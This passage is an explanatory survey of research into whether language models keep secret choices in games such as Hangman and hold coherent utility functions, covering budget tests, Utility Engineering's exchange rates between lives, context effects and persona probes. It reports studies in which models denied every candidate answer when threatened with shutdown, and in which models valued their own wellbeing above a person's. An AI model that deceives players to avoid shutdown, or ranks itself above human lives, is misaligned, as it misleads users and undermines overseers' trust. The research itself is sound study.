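To test this, Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten options and told them to choose one secretly. When asked later, they spread their answers over all ten. In other runs Shkolnikov wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was, for example, number 8. The models then gave about 99.9% of their probability to the right option, and the drift practically disappeared. This also answers a possible objection to the regeneration test, namely that the chatbot had the violin in mind and named the guitar through an unlucky draw. Such draws should be very rare. (The results come from a preprint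 by a single independent researcher, but they are what one would expect from the way the models work.)

When Shkolnikov asked for a reason, the models justified whichever option they had given, much as people defended choosing a face they had not chosen. A commenter on *There is no one there*, a LessWrong post, similarly points out that people misreport what they were thinking, and that someone who thinks of a number may forget it as the questions continue. But that person did have a number in mind at some point.

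A model that hasn't chosen an object has to make each answer fit all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. The lack of a chosen object, which they blame, is probably only part of the explanation. When they told the model its object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, it still failed in 72.5% of games.

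### Writing the secret down

Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chatbot could easily get round the problem by recording its object in a monologue hidden from the user, or in encoded form in the visible conversation. Many newer models write hidden reasoning, so they can pick a word there. But the word is available later only if the program keeps that text, and Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard it between turns.

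Google's Gemini 3 changed its secret word while hosting a game of Hangman in November 2025. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had picked GALAXY. When the player asked whether there was an A, Gemini said no, because by then it was reasoning from the word JUNGLE. Both words have six letters, so a row of six blanks would fit either.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model with access only to the public conversation can't host the game properly. Suppose the player has uncovered _A_E and guesses K. The answer has to be yes if the word is LAKE and no if it is GAME. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model must be equally likely to answer yes in each. The proof rules out secrets that differ between identical conversations, but not a model that always settles on LAKE after the same opening. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models do this.

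The team had four open models host 50 games each and stopped each game after four turns. In one copy of the conversation, they asked the model to reveal its word. In other copies, they asked about five words that fitted the game so far, including the revealed one. A model passed if it accepted the word it had revealed and rejected the other four. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness. The table gives the range of pass rates across the four models.

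| What the model could use | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The private note did about as well as the full reasoning while using roughly a tenth of the text. Commercial-style memory systems, which store and look up parts of the public conversation, scored 0–14% at Hangman because the secret word never appeared in it. The 16% and 18% are both from Qwen3 32B, which tended to name the illness openly in this game.

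A model that reasons before answering can also appear to have kept a secret when it had none. Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick in which someone thinks of four numbers, then repeats, moves and discards them as instructed. The last number left always matches one they set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1 reported a match in all 150 trials, while most models that answered without reasoning did so less than 6% of the time. But because the trick works with any four numbers, R1 could have invented its numbers only after the final question, then worked through the steps and found a match.

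Recording a choice doesn't guarantee honest answers either. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models write down their selected object in every reply. They then copied the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. Under neutral rules, no model denied every candidate, including the one it had written down. When the models were threatened with shutdown if they lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every candidate in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did.

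Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that kept its object and lied about it from one that switched to another object when a question came too close to identifying the first. Either behavior would also lower the sum in the number test, so a low sum alone doesn't show that a model has nothing in mind.

### Words a model has ready but hasn't written

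Models can settle on a word without writing it down, at least briefly, according to interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it". The model planned for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the activity representing "rabbit", the model wrote something else, so that activity had been influencing the line.

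*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models. It divides planning into two stages: representing the final word early, and choosing the words in between to lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the first stage when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, and only in the larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that researchers may be able to read a coming rhyme from a model's activity at a point where the model doesn't use it, so they have to alter the activity and check whether the rhyme changes.

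These findings show that models sometimes plan beyond the next word. But planning a line of verse is very different from keeping one answer fixed through twenty questions. The model also derives its plan from the text, so every run with the same first line starts with both "rabbit" and "habit" available. This is closer to Shanahan's set of possible objects than to the choice of a single object.

Training can fix a single word much more firmly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives examples of the conversations used to train a model to hint at a word such as "gold" without ever writing it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 models trained this way, each with its own word. In 17 of them, the word was among the top four candidates for at least one pattern in the model's internal activity.

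These models had their target before the conversation began, and it is the same in every run. If a language model has stable preferences, they are presumably more like that target than like a number picked at the start of a game. So the failures at Hangman are not evidence that models lack preferences, though they show that a model's report of what it had in mind earlier needs checking.

### Consistent answers without a target

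Consistent answers within one conversation don't show that the model had chosen a target at the start. A model that hasn't picked a number from 1 to 10 could still answer consistently by saying "no" to every question as long as at least one number still fits. If one player asks in turn whether the number is even, above 5 and above 2, three noes leave only 1. If another player asks in turn whether it is odd, below 6 and below 9, three noes leave only 10.

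Neither conversation contains a contradiction. A program that assumed a fixed target would fit both perfectly, and asking the model to confirm the number at the end would only add another consistent answer. The players' questions determined the number, and the players could discover this by going back to the start of the conversation and asking different questions.

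## 2023–2026: whether language models choose as if they had one utility function

A language model that fails at Hangman may still have stable preferences. Economists could look for them by giving the model the same budget problems they give people and checking whether one utility function would explain all its answers.

### GPT-3.5 on a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran such a test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as a human decision maker and asked it to divide 100 points between two goods whose prices changed with each decision. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The model made 25 decisions about each pair, and they repeated the whole series 100 times. They also gave the tasks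 to 347 Americans.

The table shows the average CCEI, the index that falls below 1 when choices under budgets contradict each other.

| Chooser and format | Risk | Time | Self and stranger | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT, original format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT, list of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

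Someone choosing at random would be very unlikely to pass the test, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. In the original format, GPT also chose less of whatever became more expensive, and did so more reliably than people did.

The rewording changed only how the prices appeared, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". GPT's purchases then hardly responded to the prices of the two assets, and when it divided money with a stranger, it tended to buy slightly more of whichever was more expensive. People's scores also fell, but by less than GPT's. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT falls back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when a task looks unfamiliar.

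The utility functions they fitted to the original answers suggest another reason why wording mattered. Human participants put a weight of 0.74 on their own money against the stranger's, and 0.58 on meat against tomatoes. GPT's weights were between 0.50 and 0.51 for all four pairs of goods, and its utility curves had nearly the same shape each time, close to

U = √a + √b

where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. A chooser can maximise this function by dividing the points in proportion to how many units one point buys. If a point buys two units of meat or one of tomatoes, about 67 points should go on meat and 33 on tomatoes. The original wording printed exactly the numbers that this rule needs. GPT may therefore have had one rule for dividing points and no particular tastes in food or feelings about strangers. The rule would still earn a perfect CCEI.

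Larger models' scores now depend less on the format. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the tasks about risk and strangers with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 whether they answered freely or picked from 21 options, and whether the 25 decisions came one at a time or in a single message. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, averaged 0.95 to 0.99 in the basic format, but fell as low as 0.74 when all the decisions came at once. Wang and colleagues don't describe repeating the change in price wording. A model's earlier answers were also available to it in both the one-at-a-time and single-message formats, so a high score shows that it can stay consistent within a conversation, but not that it would start the next one with the same preferences.

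Studies disagree about whether assigning a model a role changes how consistently it chooses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, roles made no difference to CCEI, but Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Rawat concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

### Moral questions

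Standard budget tests assume that more of each good is better, but someone's ideal answer to a moral question on a scale from 0 to 5 may be 2. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror 2025, first released in 2024) adapts the method to such questions. Seror asked 39 models about five moral issues, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to pick one of 100 combinations of answers. The combinations all obeyed a constraint, so moving one answer closer to the model's ideal could move another further away. The constraint changed every round, as prices do in standard budget tests.

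Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers given the same options. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have done this well, so some of the consistency is probably real. The test couldn't distinguish the other 32 from random choosers at that level. It may have been too strict, though, because a random list of 100 combinations can leave out the one a consistent model would choose.

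One of the seven successful models, Llama 3.2 1B, is very small. The estimated ideal answers of all seven lay near the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06, so a habit of picking moderate answers might explain much of the result. Seror also warns that the consistency may come from imitating how people write about morals, and that it doesn't show moral understanding.

### Five hundred outcomes

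In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used pairwise choices to study a much wider range of preferences. Their team, led from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some were personal ("You receive a kayak"), others were political or economic, and one was an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The team tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models.

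1. The model reads two outcomes, labelled A and B, and has to say which implied state of the world it would prefer, using only the letter. The team repeats each prompt ten times and also swaps the order of the outcomes.
2. The share of answers that favour each outcome, averaged over both orders, becomes the choice rate for that pair.
3. A program fits a utility to every outcome, using Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions.
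4. The program looks for pairs it hasn't asked about, whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. It asks about some of these and fits the utilities again.

The choice of pairs in step 4 matters because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. In the team's tests, choosing pairs this way gave more accurate results than using the same number of random pairs.

The fit gives each outcome its own utility and spread, so it can account for outcomes on which a model's choices are erratic. It can't reproduce a cycle of majority preferences, so it would fit a model with many cycles badly.

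### Coherence that rises with capability

Mazeika and colleagues estimated how often three outcomes chosen at random would form a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cycles. The figure was below 1% for the largest models. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their held-out choices. The team measured capability in many of these comparisons by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

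They then looked for signs that the utilities did more than summarise answers to one kind of question:

- *Gambles.* In more capable models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible results.
- *Means and ends.* More capable models tended to value a situation according to what it was likely to lead to. The pattern largely disappeared when the team made the odds unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.
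- *Internal activity.* A simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict the fitted utilities, and it did so better in larger models.
- *Free answers.* The team asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

They also checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and the labels, and put the questions after long stretches of software engineering work. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, which suggests that the broad ranking is stable. But easy comparisons raise the correlation, because almost any sensible chooser would prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact.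 Utilities that correlate strongly can still disagree about many close pairs.

The team's strongest claim is that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". They sampled each answer independently, so a model could not consult its earlier answers to stay consistent. If models only repeated scattered opinions from their training data, there would be little reason to expect those opinions to form one ranking of 500 unrelated outcomes, or to expect that ranking to predict how the same models judge gambles and answer open questions. These patterns became stronger as models became more capable, although nobody had deliberately trained for them. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the utilities are real internal structures that increasingly guide decisions, and that developers who correct only a model's outputs will leave those structures in place. *Utility Engineering* appeared later in 2025 at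 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with the same claims in its abstract.

The evidence counts against the view that models' answers are an arbitrary collection, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking reflects the model's own preferences. The utilities of different models became more alike as capability rose, and Mazeika and colleagues think overlapping training data is the likely cause. A model that had learned what people generally consider good and bad could give consistent answers by reproducing those judgments, and more capable models would reproduce them more accurately.

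Some early readers suggested that small models might have the same preferences as large ones but express them with more noise. Others replied that the formula for reading utilities from internal activity also worked better in larger models. This evidence is inconclusive because larger models have more internal activity for such a formula to use.

### Indifference and position bias

Readers also objected that a forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. The team replied that economists often use forced choices, and that an indifferent chooser will pick each option about 50% of the time, which the fit treats as equal utilities.

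This answer handles indifference well. But a person might think it wrong to rank lives by nationality and still type a letter because the instructions demand one. Her answers could look like indifference, or like a preference if some habit made her choose one option more often. A utility function requires complete preferences, and a format that accepts only "A" or "B" can't reveal incomplete ones.

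Critics also raised a more specific worry about position bias. On close questions, GPT-4o often picked option A regardless of which outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked option B. When such answers are averaged over both orders, each outcome is chosen about half the time. Critics argued that this averaging hid a bias stronger than many of the preferences the method was supposed to measure.

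Mazeika and colleagues answered that these models express indifference by always picking the same letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled A. In both orders, it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also helped the fitted utilities predict held-out choices in a wide range of models.

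Both findings fit the team's explanation, but they would also fit a simple position bias that overrides weak preferences. Suppose a model would choose the car 69% of the time if position had no effect. A bias towards A might raise this to 93% when the car is A and lower it to 31% when the car is B. The average, 62%, still shows a preference for the car but understates its strength. A much stronger bias would bring the average close to 50%, and the model would then appear indifferent in the fit despite having a preference.

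Varying the sum of money in smaller steps could help to separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,500 to the car. If it still picked A in both orders at $3,500, and at $4,000, the bias would be hiding a preference. The distinction matters because people who ask a model for a decision usually list the options in only one order.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

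The results that attracted most attention were exchange rates between lives. The team asked GPT-4o to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries survive a terminal illness. They fitted the utilities for each country with a curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people, and worked out how many people from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It would also trade about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the same model might deny such preferences if someone asked about them directly.

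Critics pointed out that the ten-to-one rate is a calculation from fitted curves, not a trade that anyone saw GPT-4o make. The calculation can turn a mild preference into a startling number. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

Suppose a model chooses the Japanese group 68% of the time when both groups are the same size. If the difference between the groups' randomly varying utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the average gap is about 0.46. The exchange rate also depends on a, which measures how strongly utility depends on the number of survivors. The same 68% gives an exchange rate of 1.6 to 1 if a is 1, and 10 to 1 if a is 0.2. A large exchange rate can therefore result from a strong preference about nationality or a weak preference for saving more people.

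The team replied that the curves fitted very closely and that they had left out any that didn't. This answers the worry that the curves were the wrong shape for the utilities. It doesn't show that GPT-4o would make the trade if someone offered it, or use the same rate when advising a hospital.

One reader reran the experiment with the team's code and found another problem. The original question could be read as asking which piece of news the model would rather hear, in which case people in one group could survive without anyone in the other dying. When the reader rewrote each option to specify who would live and who would die, the preferences between countries and between religions became much weaker in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

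The team responded that the new wording described different states of the world, so the utilities need not match. They also said that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when the model could reason before answering, and agreed that the model has no single utility function for all conditions. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that the ten-to-one rate applies only to a particular wording and to answers given without reasoning first, so it can't be the rate at which GPT-4o values lives in general.

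### Training for consistency

If consistency is desirable, developers could train for it. Andrews proposes giving a model many invented budget problems, calculating the CCEI of its choices, and using 1 − CCEI as a penalty in training. The shopper with the bread and milk, who scored 0.8, would receive a penalty of 0.2. Developers wouldn't have to label the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's choices are with each other.

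For the same reason, the penalty doesn't limit which goals the model can have. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible goals, so developers would still need other kinds of training. Coherent models can also differ in their preferences. Buchanan and Foster found few cycles in models' investment choices, but their estimates of the underlying preferences differed by nearly a factor of four between model families.

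In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) have doubts about such a penalty, partly because the CCEI is sensitive to how an experimenter designs the choices. Instead, they took Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, and trained it further on the purchases of simulated consumers who satisfied GARP. They tested it on data from 154 real people who had each made 50 investment choices. Given a person's first 35 choices, the retrained model predicted the next one with 31% less error than the original, and the next five to fifteen with 17–18% less.

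Only 20 of those 154 people satisfied GARP. Assuming a stable utility function can evidently improve predictions even when the assumption is false for most people in the sample. Chronos-2 learned to forecast people's choices, but the experiment doesn't show that it acquired preferences of its own.

Aguiar and Kashaev's simulated consumers also show that a perfect score doesn't imply that a utility function produced the choices. For each set of prices, a program divided the budget at random, checked the result against the consumer's earlier purchases, and tried again if it violated GARP. By Afriat's theorem, every history that passes is consistent with some utility function, but the program didn't use one to generate the choices. Similarly, a language model in a guessing game can give answers that fit its previous ones without having picked a secret number.

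A model trained with Andrews's penalty could instead learn to follow an actual utility function, but we couldn't tell from its score whether it had. The coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found is more informative, because developers had not trained the models for it and the models could not check their earlier answers. If developers start to reward consistency directly, a high score will mainly show that the training succeeded.

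Developers can also train a model to have preferences they choose. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of six simulated American citizens on each question, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Coming from training doesn't make these preferences any less the model's own, since any preferences it had before also came from training. But the closer match could mean either that the model now wants what the citizens want or that it has only learned to predict their votes.

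## 2025–2026: fitted preferences under new wordings, tasks and personas

Researchers usually fit a utility function to a model's answers to one kind of prompt. Since 2025, several teams have asked for the same choices in a different answer format, in the middle of a writing task, or from a model playing a character, to see whether the ranking survives. There are three main ways to read an inconsistent record of choices:

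- The model has one ranking, and its answers depart from it at random. A new wording or task should then leave the ranking where it was.
- The model has one ranking per context. Its choices should be orderly while the prompt stays the same, and change when the task or character changes.
- The model has several rankings at once, and each answer follows one of them, like the office worker's choice of lunch. Its choices may then form cycles even if the prompt never changes.

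### The option to have no preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. The team changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. This often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. The team set the models to always give their most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain these shifts.

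Less direct questions gave similar results. The models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating made a significant difference for three of the six pairs of tones, and changing the number of points on the rating scale did so for five.

Khan and colleagues then looked at the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

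They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked, which is close to Slovic's view of people. But the test doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless. The team averaged over both orders, so even an indifferent chooser with a position bias should have scored the countries about equally on the four-point scale too. An employer may sincerely say that nationality doesn't matter to her and still pick her compatriots when two candidates are equally good. GPT-4o may also have a preference too weak to mention, or it may have learned to give a neutral answer whenever someone asks what lives are worth.

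Choices between unequal numbers of people would help separate these explanations. A model that is indifferent to nationality should save ten people rather than nine, whichever country the ten come from. A model that still answered "No preference" would be declining to compare lives at all.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues had varied the language, spelling and phrasing of their questions, but they hadn't placed the choices within another task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices with no surrounding task and within four writing tasks: a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a vlog script. A line before the question named the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task. The models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2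 million choices.

The first experiment compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. Across all pairs of contexts, the model's rankings of the countries differed significantly in 37% of cases. Even for democracy and life expectancy, which have published figures, the share was 31%.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the team also tried paraphrasing the question and changing how randomly the model picks its words. Context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (about 3 expected by chance), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (about 1.5 expected) and randomness in 8 of 150 (about 7.5 expected), so only the result for context was clearly above chance. Context also shifted all five models in the same direction. Each leaned more towards the Global South than its own average in vlog scripts, and more towards the Global North when the question stood alone.

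The second experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, though easy comparisons again raise that figure. For outcomes that saved or lengthened lives in different regions, the lowest correlation between any two contexts averaged 0.71, and was only 0.42 for Qwen3 30B. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

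Exchange rates were less stable than rankings, because they can change even when the ranking doesn't. Suppose a model writing a news article gives saving a life a utility of 2 and a gain of $1 million a utility of 1, with "no change" set at 0. When it writes a Reddit post, the utilities are 2.5 and 0.5. Saving a life ranks first both times, but the exchange rate rises from two of these gains per life to five.

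For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. The figure was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this spread must be estimation error, since the largest of five uncertain estimates will always exceed the smallest, and a ratio of utilities becomes very unstable if either is close to zero. That probably explains many of the extreme cases, where rates shifted by a factor of 38 or more.

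When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other contexts, including the question on its own. A safety test that used that question alone would have missed this reversal.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a change in a model's choices reflects a change in what it prefers or in what it thinks the user expects. Either way, a ranking fitted in one context poorly predicts choices between closely ranked options in another.

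Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found more stability. They asked nine open models how likely a described traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports as a destination, and ran the same test with restaurants and products. The most probable options settled after a few repetitions. The team then changed details such as the traveller's background or the season, and measured the effect by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.13 to 0.33 after these changes, compared with 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes.

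The choice of model mattered more than the prompt, but the largest prompt effects were nearly as big as the smallest differences between models. Some variation between prompts is also desirable, since a student and a pensioner may fly to different places. Huang and colleagues used a setting that makes answers less random, and the models were estimating a traveller's choices, not making their own. The results are about as consistent with a separate ranking for each context as with a single ranking overall.

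### Testing for a single ranking

If a model's rankings differ only between contexts, its choices should be orderly when the prompt stays the same. Chawla and colleagues tested this on seven open models with four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The team used four wordings, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters. The test has four steps:

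1. Rank the items by their average win rate.
2. Take every three items A, B and C in that order, and measure how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A should beat C at least 80% of the time but does so only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 points.
3. Fit a rising curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice rate. The curve can have any shape, as long as it passes through one half at zero.
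4. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, and check whether chance alone would produce an average shortfall as large as the real one.

In symbols, the shortfall for each three items is

max(0, max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C))

The real shortfall was larger than chance would explain in nearly every case. It remained significant when the team analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so wording and order can't fully explain it. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

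The size of the effect varied widely. With wording and order fixed, the typical excess over chance was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. With this many answers, a test can detect a departure that barely affects predictions.

Failing the test rules out only a single set of scores with independent noise that is equally large for every item. One ranking with unequal noise can also fail, as the example with erratic handwriting showed, though it can't produce majority cycles like the one about the athlete.

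Chawla and colleagues write that no random utility model can explain their data, using the term to mean fixed scores plus independent, identically distributed noise. Economists use the term more broadly, for any model in which a chooser's utilities vary at random, including mixtures of rankings. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues go on to propose is therefore a random utility model in the economists' sense.

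### How many rankings?

In their mixture model, each choice starts with a random draw of one ranking from up to five. The model then either tosses a coin, which allows for cases where it has no real view, or follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores:

P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−d_k))]

Here π_k is the probability of drawing ranking k, α_k is the chance of a coin toss, and d_k is A's score minus B's in that ranking.

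To count the rankings, the team used an effective number,

exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k)

which gives less weight to rankings that the model seldom uses. Two equally common rankings count as 2, but a 90–10 split counts as only 1.4. The table gives the results, with a dagger where the fitting procedure did not work properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
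| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6† | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5† | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8† | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0† |

The figures close to 5 may be too low, since the fit allowed at most five rankings. On artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

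On moral dilemmas, at least, several rankings may reflect several value systems. When the team fitted the mixture to people's answers, the most common ranking favored children and pregnant women, and another favored doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the most common human one.

But four of the seven models also had several rankings of cities by population, which doesn't depend on values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one, so it misplaced the city each time. A single ranking doesn't necessarily show confidence either. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model that knows little about half-lives may default to one uninformative order.

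The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts choices that were not used to fit it. The team left out all the answers about some pairs and fitted the models to the rest. The mixture usually predicted the left-out answers at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

The mixture can't be the whole explanation, though. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, even though the earlier test had rejected one ranking with equal noise. Unequal noise might account for some of these cases. So might correlated noise, which Chawla and colleagues say they can't distinguish from a mixture. For example, two dilemmas that both involve a pregnant woman may rise and fall in value together, like the red bus and the blue one.

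The rankings are also hard to take literally for another reason. As with the secret numbers, a model that answers without reasoning can't have drawn a ranking at random before the program draws its answer. For such a model, the mixture is a compact description of its answer probabilities. A model that reasons first could reach a different viewpoint in each run, which would be much more like drawing a ranking.

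### Seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested directly for a mixture of rankings. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, to choose the worse of two briefly described violations of different moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The team read each model's answer probabilities instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

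A single ranking of the principles matched the majority choice on every pair in 36 of the 60 sets, but it matched at least 90% of choices on every pair in only eight. A mixture of rankings could explain 13 sets.

A single ranking passed more often than a mixture of many because the majority test puts no limit on how erratic the choices are. Suppose a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges A worse than C only 55% of the time. The order ABC passes the majority test. But any ranking that makes A worse than B and B worse than C also makes A worse than C. To fit a mixture of rankings, the model would therefore have to judge A worse than C 100% of the time.

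Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model can't explain the sets that failed the mixture test either, because both are random utility models in the economists' sense. The result is therefore evidence against a mixture of several rankings, but it doesn't support one stable ranking with ordinary noise.

Much of the inconsistency came from the order of presentation. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing it changed the ranking of the principles or produced different violations of transitivity. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. A ranking that applies to only one order of presentation is nearly useless for predicting anything else, even if one could say that the model has a separate ranking for each order.

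When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models now passed both the majority test and the mixture test. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

Averaging is a sensible way to cancel position bias, and the agreement about physical harm probably reflects a real tendency. But the averaged ranking poorly predicts how a model will answer a particular question. The models in this test answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

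### Where a model weighs two tasks

A persona is a character that a model plays, and most chatbots play a helpful assistant by default. Giving a model another persona doesn't necessarily give it the preferences of the people it is meant to represent. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between the answers of people in different countries. With a prompt optimised on real answers, it was about twice that gap.

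Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose between two tasks at a time, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and used the choices to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt.

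On new tasks, the probe's estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A similar formula that used only a separate program's representation of the text did worse, so the probe was detecting more than the subject of the task.

The team next gave Gemma an evil persona, whose utilities had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15). The probe's correlation with the evil persona's utilities was 0.24. This is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation, but a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences would have had a correlation of −0.15. The probe also rated harmless tasks above harmful ones for the assistant, and the reverse for the evil persona.

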